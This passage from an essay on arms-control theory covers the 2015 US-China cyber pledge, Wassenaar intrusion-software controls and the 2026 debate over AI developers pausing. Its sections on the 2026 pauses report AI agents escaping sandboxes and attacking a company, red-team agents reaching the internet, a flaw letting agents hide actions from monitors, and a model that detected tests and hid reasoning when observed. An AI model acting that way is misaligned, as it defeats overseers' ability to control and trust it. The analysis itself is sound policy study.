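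The pledge left both governments free to spy on each other's officials and armed forces, and to steal weapon designs for military use. It covered private hackers only if a government knowingly supported them. Each side promised to answer the other's requests for information about malicious activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the answers, with a hotline for disputes. The text included no inspections or penalties, but Obama threatened sanctions against persistent hackers when he announced it (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015).

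Because the two governments negotiated and published the wording, the pledge was a formal agreement, though not a treaty. The threats that preceded it were coercion, which the definition of tacit bargaining excludes. According to a transcript from the Obama administration (2015), Obama told reporters that the American government did not hack for commercial gain. If that was true, the United States gave up nothing it wanted, and only China had to change its behaviour. A limit on AI would be harder to agree on, because both countries would have to give up something they value.

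### What happened to the hacking

FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 successful intrusions by these groups, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the monthly count at more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These counts seem to include every intrusion still in progress, since 262 intrusions over 40 months would average fewer than seven new ones a month. Some of the fall may therefore reflect companies finding and expelling hackers who were already in their networks.

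The fall in Chinese economic cyber espionage in the US began in mid-2014, soon after the first indictments and more than a year before the pledge. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, also before the pledge, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suggests China may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. The pledge cannot have started the fall, though the threat of sanctions may have steepened it.

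FireEye also credits changes inside China. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption targeted officers who used state resources for their own purposes. If some of the theft was for private profit, Xi had his own reasons to stop it. But FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change across the groups. One group kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 while it broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Another apparently stopped attacking American organisations and went after targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

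The hackers may also have become harder to catch. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a widespread view that the groups had reduced the activity that gave them away, and quotes a specialist who thought China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. FireEye could count only the hacking that its own products and investigators detected, so its count would fall if the hackers became stealthier. Stealth probably explains part of the fall, but the data cannot show how much.

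In June 2016 China appeared to be keeping its hacking pledge, according to security executives and government advisers quoted in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Yet 13 groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan since September 2015. In one case hackers gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to copy them out. Because such software can guide a missile or a merchant ship, the theft would break the pledge if the files were meant for a Chinese company but not if they were meant for the army. FireEye acknowledges that it cannot classify such cases without seeing what becomes of the data.

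American officials later concluded that commercial theft had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security and broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, in a campaign that began around 2014. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated the 2015 commitment. If the allegations are true, some of the theft had never stopped. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on China, partly over stolen technology, so it had less left to threaten.

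### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. Each member writes its own rules, which the group cannot enforce, and may grant any licence it likes.

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, activists found that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by getting "intrusion software" added to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control list in December 2013 (Hinck, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, 2018). They wanted to make business harder for companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam, which SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over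 Wassenaar Arrangement* names as the intended targets.

The definition covered software designed to escape detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted data or made a program run instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the products used to create, deliver or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself, apparently to spare researchers who exchange captured samples. In an objection published by Just Security, critics doubted this distinction and asked how a security auditor's rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, differed from the tool that installs it.

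To show that a software flaw is dangerous, researchers often write an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of the flaw, and send it to the company that can fix the problem. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under which almost any exploit sent abroad, or shared with a foreign national, might need a licence. The proposal also covered commercial products for testing a network's defences and made no exception for research. The proposal drew 264 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

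Symantec and FireEye, which sell protection against hackers, complained that the Wassenaar definition itself covered their products. Antivirus programs also hook into other software and change how it runs. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who advised the American negotiators, called the aim "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, but warned that defenders would be unable to share information they needed to analyse flaws and malware.

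The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. By then the other members had adopted the controls, according to an opinion article in The Hill, and in December 2016 they rejected narrower American wording. A year later they accepted several changes. The control on software now covered products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it. Updates authorised by a computer's owner became exempt. The members also exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, but kept their right to check that exporters were not abusing the exemption.

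That last exemption depends on purpose, so a researcher can send an exploit to a software company without a licence but may need one to send the same exploit to a foreign police force. Hinck points out that the definition of intrusion software remained broad, so defensive products that served neither exempted purpose could still fall under it. The Commerce Department issued a rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original decision.

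It is doubtful that export controls have curbed the surveillance trade. The European Union has had intrusion software on its export control list since 2015, but reports kept appearing that European companies were selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

Neither limit on hacking included inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals often refuse them. A state will comply only if it expects cheating to be detected. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country, or what other weapons it has. If no level of access shows one side enough while keeping the other safe, the two won't reach a deal, even though both would gain from one.

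In their model, a state that arms in secret pays a cost *c* and has a chance *s* of succeeding in each period. Success brings it *G* more than it would have if caught and punished. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with chance *t*. Whether the attempt succeeds or the rival detects it, the state loses the reward for compliance, which is at most *R*. Ignoring discounting, the rival can make compliance worthwhile if

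[*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*]*R* ≥ *sG* − *c*.

Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival must be able to detect at least 22% of failed attempts. This minimum rises when cheating is likely to succeed sooner, reaching 62.5% if the chance of success is 20%.

Spies and satellites can sometimes check compliance with an arms agreement without anyone's permission. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because such ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. In Iraq in the 1990s outside observation was not enough, and inspections were dangerous for the regime because the office that had concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons also protected his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam kept obstructing inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programmes.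 American negotiators had avoided this problem in the 1980s by devising a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

The theory is most useful when both sides want a deal. A government with Deadlock preferences would also refuse inspections, so refusal alone does not show that secrecy is the obstacle.

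To verify the 2015 pledge from inside China, American officials would have had to watch Chinese hackers at work and follow stolen files into Chinese companies. China could have demanded the same access to the National Security Agency. Neither government would likely have agreed. The pledge was workable without inspectors only because theft leaves traces on the victim's computers, which the victim is free to search. Those traces can help identify a thief, but they do not show who received the files.

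### Which technologies states can limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need more intrusive inspections when distinguishability is low, and those inspections expose more secrets when integration is high.

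| Technology | Distinguishable? | Highly integrated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Hacking tools | No | Yes | No arms control agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". It also includes drones, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime.

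A technology can move into or out of the dead zone as its uses change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, its space rockets looked different, and the two countries signed an agreement limiting missiles. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to these visible differences, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The disagreement matters for AI because better sensors will help little if military and civilian systems look the same from the outside.

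The problem with the 2013 Wassenaar text was low distinguishability. It defined a weapon by what the code does, but code that tests a network's defences does much the same thing as code that breaks through them. Integration made this mistake serious, because so many companies depended on the tools the text covered. The members could still agree on the text because it did not require them to give up their own hacking tools or admit inspectors.

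### AI models and AI chips

AI models belong in the dead zone on both measures. Vaynman and Volpe expect any sign of a system's military purpose to lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They also expect states to refuse this access because AI will be part of so many weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". Frontier models fit this description well, since their military and civilian uses look alike from outside. An export rule for models that can write exploits would also face the Wassenaar drafting problem, because defenders want those models too.

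AI chips are harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe exclude microprocessors from their study because a component is not a weapon in itself, but they write that most of the technologies they excluded would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated. AI chips would probably score the same way, because a chip that trains a medical model can also train one that selects targets. However, chips are far easier to count than copies of a model. Customs officers can also stop a shipment of chips, as American export controls on sales to China require, but they cannot stop a file sent over the internet.

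States could use this difference by limiting all large training runs, so that inspectors would have to measure the computing but not determine whether it was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to prevent secret preparations for mechanised war. Such a ban would have been easier to check than one on military vehicles alone, but it would have sacrificed all the civilian benefits. A limit on training compute would sacrifice less, since existing models could stay in service, but the loss would grow with the value of better models.

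Nuclear material offers a partial model for limits on chips. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing it is easier to verify than a ban on making it into bombs, because production plants are large and few, while bombs could be assembled at many military bases. Chip factories and large data centres resemble the production plants in this respect. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces, while inspecting a data centre may expose the secrets of hundreds of companies and perhaps the army. Inspectors of AI training therefore need a tool, similar to the missile sensor of the 1980s, that can detect a forbidden training run without exposing everything else on the machines.

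For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capabilities, and watch for its effects. The 2015 pledge did this by banning one kind of theft without restricting either country's hacking tools. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. American companies could absorb further thefts while officials worked out whether China was keeping its promise, but a country might not recover from a single attack with a pathogen designed with an AI model's help.

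## A developer that holds back alone

An AI company can stop a training run or withhold a finished model without a rival's consent or outside inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both did so in 2026. They have also promised restraint in advance, but each company can change its own promises. In October and November 2026, writers on AI safety debated whether a developer that fears its own technology should take the more drastic step of stopping altogether, whatever its competitors do.

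### Promises to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

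The reasoning behind such a condition is that a company level with its rivals achieves little by stopping, because someone else soon builds the same model, perhaps with less care. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the general argument. Safety costs money and time, since a company has to monitor its training runs and delay them when something looks risky. Only a company with a lead and some market power can afford this. If the leaders paused, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. (The technology company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says that his views are independent of it.)

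But a rule that requires only a clear leader to pause doesn't apply when two companies are level. According to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By that measure Anthropic had no lead, so the new condition would not have required it to pause, even in circumstances where the old pledge would have. If every developer adopted the same rule, developers in a close race could all continue past any danger point without breaking it.

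OpenAI's safety framework, published a year earlier in 2025, has a different escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier offer a defense of this clause. A company that knows it can respond to a reckless rival loses less by being careful first, so it needs less trust to start. By publishing the clause, OpenAI also warns rivals that cutting corners may gain them little.

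But one careless company is enough to trigger a clause like this. Suppose OpenAI has five competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With ten competitors it is 65%. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for the others, much as one defector can in Oye's example with twenty players.

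Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, concludes that companies cannot be trusted to slow down on their own. Each one decides what counts as dangerous, grades its own models and can change the threshold whenever it likes. Anthropic's change of policy supports her conclusion, because a rival that had slowed down in the belief that Anthropic would keep its pledge would have had no recourse once Anthropic removed it.

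When Anthropic dropped the pledge, the newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused some of their training in response to accidents, not because a pledge required it.

### Withholding a finished model

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of users because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Restricting it gave defenders a chance to repair some of those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

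The head start over OpenAI was short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had results comparable to those of Mythos Preview in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The test uses a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. One model completed all 32 steps in six of ten runs and the other in three of ten, which is too small a gap to rank them. If both models had the same chance of success, a little under half, a gap at least that large would occur by luck in about a quarter of such comparisons.

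A month's head start is still useful to a software company that already knows about a flaw and only has to fix it, but much less useful to a hospital or a water company that takes half a year to install updates. Anthropic could decide who used its own model, but the value of that decision depended on how far behind the next developer was.

Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Mythos Preview, but it could still use the model internally and sell newer ones. By early December, customers could use Claude Fable 5.2 through a $200-a-month subscription, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Zvi in *AI #197*.

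### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and attacked another company. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Rodriguez gives a second reason for the pause, which is that OpenAI had found its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to be extremely good at hacking. OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.)

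A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced a partial pause.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
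| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) | Several weeks |

OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. OpenAI repaired what they found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training. It also gave a rather narrow assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially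 exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Nobody outside the company had confirmed that the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

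The end of the August pause raises a similar doubt. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested the model found that it could detect that it was being tested about half the time, so it may have behaved well only because of the test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Pausing until models pass safety tests gives little assurance that they are safe if they can detect the tests.

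OpenAI also held back a finished model that autumn. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Less than eight weeks after Reuters reported the decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

### What the pauses cost

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. A company that pauses can lose customers, investors and researchers, who may all prefer whichever company has the better model.

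OpenAI seems to have lost little technical progress. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year, or about 0.4 points in 11 days. OpenAI would have lost that much only if all its progress had stopped, and many of its staff could carry on with other work.

Comparisons between products fit this estimate, though they are weak evidence. On 7 September GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were level on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. In November their successors were level on Epoch's index, but OpenAI's model was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The pauses may have contributed to that gap, but Anthropic had also interrupted some of its training, and two models can differ by three points for many other reasons.

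The September pause went further than the one in August because it covered internal use. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If taken literally, switching off every agent would remove three quarters of the company's research labour. OpenAI switched off only its most capable models, and a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a researcher's. But the figure is a reason to expect that a pause on internal use will slow research much more as agents take over more of the work.

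For a related reason, Rodriguez expects pausing to put a developer further behind as AI improves. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could do several months' worth of research in that time.

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every four months. A company that pauses for one month then stands at 84% of its rival's level. If capability doubles every month, the same pause leaves it at 50%. In both cases the company is one month behind, and it stays one month behind if it later progresses as its rival did, but the relative gap in capability is larger when progress is faster. A company that fears progress will speed up therefore has a reason to pause early, when a month's delay leaves a smaller gap.

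By December both companies were training and releasing models again. Anthropic went public on 19 November, so it will also have to explain any future pause to shareholders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to pace itself, and several rivals had responded. Zvi reports that Amodei listed steps Anthropic had taken alone towards this in a second essay.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

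None of these pauses lasted longer than a few weeks, and none came with a demand that anyone else stop. Some people who worry about AI go much further, arguing that a company that believes its product might kill everyone should unconditionally stop making it.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this view in *Against SURA*, using an acronym he coined for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition quoted by Zvi, SURA requires three things of people who take the danger seriously. Companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees must quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

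He divides the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he supports and considers the best outcome. Plan C covers what to do if there is no such pause. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, sets out its steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). First, the companies that care about safety race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use the time gained to work on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match human values. They release the aligned AI at the last moment before the others catch up.

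Alexander thinks that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies, and SURA would remove them. A company that stops for good also has no lead to use for safety work and no influence over what the eventual winner builds. On this view, SURA risks Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. Alexander also argues that it would make even a global pause less likely.

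In an exchange quoted by Zvi, he puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, but gives a really good version of Plan C a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

### Replies to Alexander

Zvi accepts what he regards as Alexander's strongest point, that people should support a global pause while preparing for its failure, but he objects that Alexander compares extremes. If every careful person left every leading company, Plan C would probably suffer. But nobody can bring that about, and the choice is whether a few more people should quit or the companies should face a little more pressure. He thinks reasonable pressure probably helps, even for Plan C. He also finds it obvious that people who resign and raise the alarm get attention.

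Zvi also argues that working to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, even if someone else would do it otherwise. Alexander had compared such work with paying to use a frontier model, which also supports the companies. Zvi rejects the comparison because one customer's subscription contributes very little, while a researcher's work may contribute a lot. He accepts that a person might decide to do the wrong thing for the sake of its consequences, but asks them not to pretend that it isn't wrong.

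He also doubts that Plan C would work. The techniques it relies on may fail, and even if they could succeed, he thinks the companies are not careful enough to carry them out. A company might also solve alignment and still have no good plan for what to do with the AI it had built. The accidents of 2026 give some support to his doubt about the companies' carefulness. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through configuration mistakes in services the company ran, and Plan C would require such companies to do much harder things under more pressure.

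Vitalik objects to Plan C for a different reason. He asks whether the world would be better if everyone behaved this way. Anyone who believes in their own good intentions can decide to race ahead so that worse people do not get there first. A nationalist who wants his country to dominate AI says much the same thing more crudely, and acts the same way. The security dilemma gives this objection some force, since a rival sees only a competitor trying to get as far ahead as possible and so has a strong reason to speed up.

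Alexander replied that this misdescribes his preferences. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him repeating that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to do so.

That second choice is the weakest part of Plan C. The companies are supposed to strike their bargain when AI is about to become superintelligent, which is when a company would gain most by breaking it. If that company's lead proved decisive, nobody could punish it afterwards. Waiting has some advantages, because safety researchers learn more from stronger models and the danger may be easier to demonstrate. But the companies would be attempting their first joint pause when the stakes were highest.

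### A pause with a way back

Much of this argument assumes that a company that stops must stop for good. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on Alexander's blog, makes fun of a similar confusion. One speaker keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and the other keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander makes the same kind of mistake in *Against SURA* by attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause.

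Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes a better form of unilateral pause. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the people who worked on them to alignment and to improving its existing products, rather than firing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It then invites other companies and countries to help adapt and strengthen that definition. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

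The example below shows how much difference the last step makes. Its first figure follows from Alexander's 25% chance of disaster, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| What the company does | What the others do | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continue | 75% |
| Stops | Stop too | 95% |
| Stops for good | Continue | 70% |
| Stops for a while, then resumes | Continue | 74% |

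If the chance that the others follow is *a*, stopping for good is worth the risk when 95*a* + 70(1 − *a*) ≥ 75, which requires *a* to be at least 20%. A pause that ends if nobody follows is worth the risk when 95*a* + 74(1 − *a*) ≥ 75, which requires *a* to be only about 5%. The threshold is lower because the company risks one percentage point instead of five.

The example also shows how the two sides of the SURA debate can agree entirely about how rivals would behave and still disagree about whether to stop. Someone who shares Alexander's hopes for the best version of Plan C might put the chance of a good outcome from continuing at 90%. If stopping for good again lowers that chance by five points when nobody follows, *a*, the chance of being followed, must reach 50% to justify stopping. Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless might put the chance of a good outcome from continuing at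 10%, and would need only a 6% chance of being followed.

A rival that knows the pause will end may wait it out. This would lower *a*, the chance that the others follow, but *a* would have to fall a long way before a temporary pause became worse than a permanent stop. If the others had a 20% chance of following a permanent stop and only a 10% chance of following a temporary one, the temporary pause would still be slightly better, at 76% against 75%.

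Irving himself raises the harder problem of how the company would know whether others had followed. It has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour, and companies seldom act on such evidence. He therefore does not think it is always easier to persuade a company to pause conditionally than unconditionally. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's pause. Anthropic must have trained the model earlier, so although the launch may have looked like a refusal to slow down, others could not tell from it whether Anthropic was training another model.

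What Irving calls a unilateral pause is a form of tacit bargaining. A single company can begin it without anyone's agreement, but the company wants its competitors to stop too, cannot force them to, and will resume if they don't. Garwin's proposed nuclear cut, with its six-week deadline, is similar. OpenAI's pauses were fully unilateral, because they ended when the company was satisfied with its own security, regardless of what Anthropic and Google were doing. They are therefore little evidence of whether a rival would stop if invited to.

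The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses show how hard it would be for a developer to tell whether a rival had accepted its offer of mutual restraint. OpenAI's September pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of its best models, while Anthropic's covered only its riskier training environments. If either company had promised to resume unless the other matched its pause, its managers would have had to decide whether the other's pause counted as a match.

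## Developers that match each other's pledges

In tacit bargaining, rivals communicate through actions, and it is often hard to judge whether one side's move matches the other's. George Downs and David Rocke point out in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987) that states rarely rely on actions alone, and that the theory becomes more relevant the more they do. Rival AI companies also used both words and actions. Their chief executives exchanged public promises within a day in September 2026, and two of the companies spent the autumn acting on them.

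### Opening moves and replies

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the Cold War arms race that he called GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, invites its rival to reciprocate, and makes the concession on the announced date whether or not the rival has agreed. It then makes several more, since a suspicious rival may dismiss the first as a trick. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions are larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers that particular move and then returns to the plan.

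Tit-for-Tat, a less patient strategy than Osgood's plan, opens by cooperating and then copies its rival's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and he explained why Tit-for-Tat won in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). But if one of two Tit-for-Tat players mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the cycle can continue. Osgood's plan copes better with mistakes, but a rival that means to race can exploit it for longer.

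### The simulation of 1987

Downs and Rocke used a simulation to study how large an opening gesture should be. Two states have been arming for some time, each at the rate that suits it best. A state's payoff depends on both sides' levels of arms and on the cost of changing its own. The cost of an increase grows with the square of its size, because factories and legislatures struggle with sudden expansions. One state then builds less than usual, and its rival follows one of three strategies:

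- It reciprocates, matching whatever increase or cut the first state made last time.
- It builds regardless, repeating its own last increase.
- It reciprocates cautiously. If the first state has built less than the rival did, the rival goes only halfway, choosing the midpoint between the first state's last increase and its own.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the size of the gesture matters. Suppose each missile is worth 60 to the state that builds it, building *x* missiles a year costs *x*<sup>2</sup>, and each missile the rival builds does 40 of harm. Each state's own production is then worth 60*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup> a year, which peaks at 900 when it builds 30 missiles. If one state builds 20 instead, the value of its production falls by 100, to 800.

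| Rival's strategy | Missiles it builds next | Harm avoided | Net gain from the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocates | 20 | 400 | 300 |
| Reciprocates cautiously | 25 | 200 | 100 |
| Builds regardless | 30 | 0 | −100 |

Cutting *g* missiles lowers a side's payoff by *g*<sup>2</sup>, while a reciprocating rival's reply raises it by 40*g*, so small cuts lose little relative to what they may gain. If the rival reciprocates with probability *p* and otherwise builds regardless, the expected gain from one exchange is 40*pg* − *g*<sup>2</sup>, which is highest when *g* is 20*p*. The best cut is therefore 10 missiles when *p* is 1/2 and five when *p* is 1/4.

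Misreading, on the other hand, is a reason to make a larger cut. Downs and Rocke built a bias into how the states in their simulation read each other. They wrote that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would have been historically naive. Suppose each side in the example sees five more missiles than the other builds. If one side cuts its production to 20, the rival sees 25 and builds 25. The first side then sees 30 and concludes that its rival ignored the cut. If it had cut to 10, the rival would have built 15, and the first side would have seen 20 and recognised a response.

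Downs and Rocke compared the payoff from gestures of different sizes with the payoff from making none, first against a rival that builds regardless and then against one that reciprocates. They also tested seven strategies against all three kinds of rival and worked out which did best for each set of beliefs about the rival. In their simulation, both states start at their preferred rate, so a failed gesture can't make the race much worse. Among AI companies it could, because a company that sees a rival slow down may raise more money and speed up.

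### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Because they asked for the ability to slow down, the request required no sacrifice from the companies. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, it would be too late to coordinate when the need arose.

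On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it for alignment work. His plan had three steps:

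1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

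Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, embedding evaluators. The evaluators do not slow AI development, but Amodei considered them the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place among a bank's employees.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised that his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would restrain release but not training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto writes in *The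 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of these replies, only Altman's included a promise that outsiders could later check.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down unless it is sure the other won't take advantage. But that reluctance would fit a Stag Hunt just as well, in which case good evidence that the rival would slow down too would be enough to produce restraint. Public statements cannot show which game they are in, because a company that intended to cheat would make the same ones. Martin also notes that AI shares fell in the week after the essay.

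### What the companies had done by December

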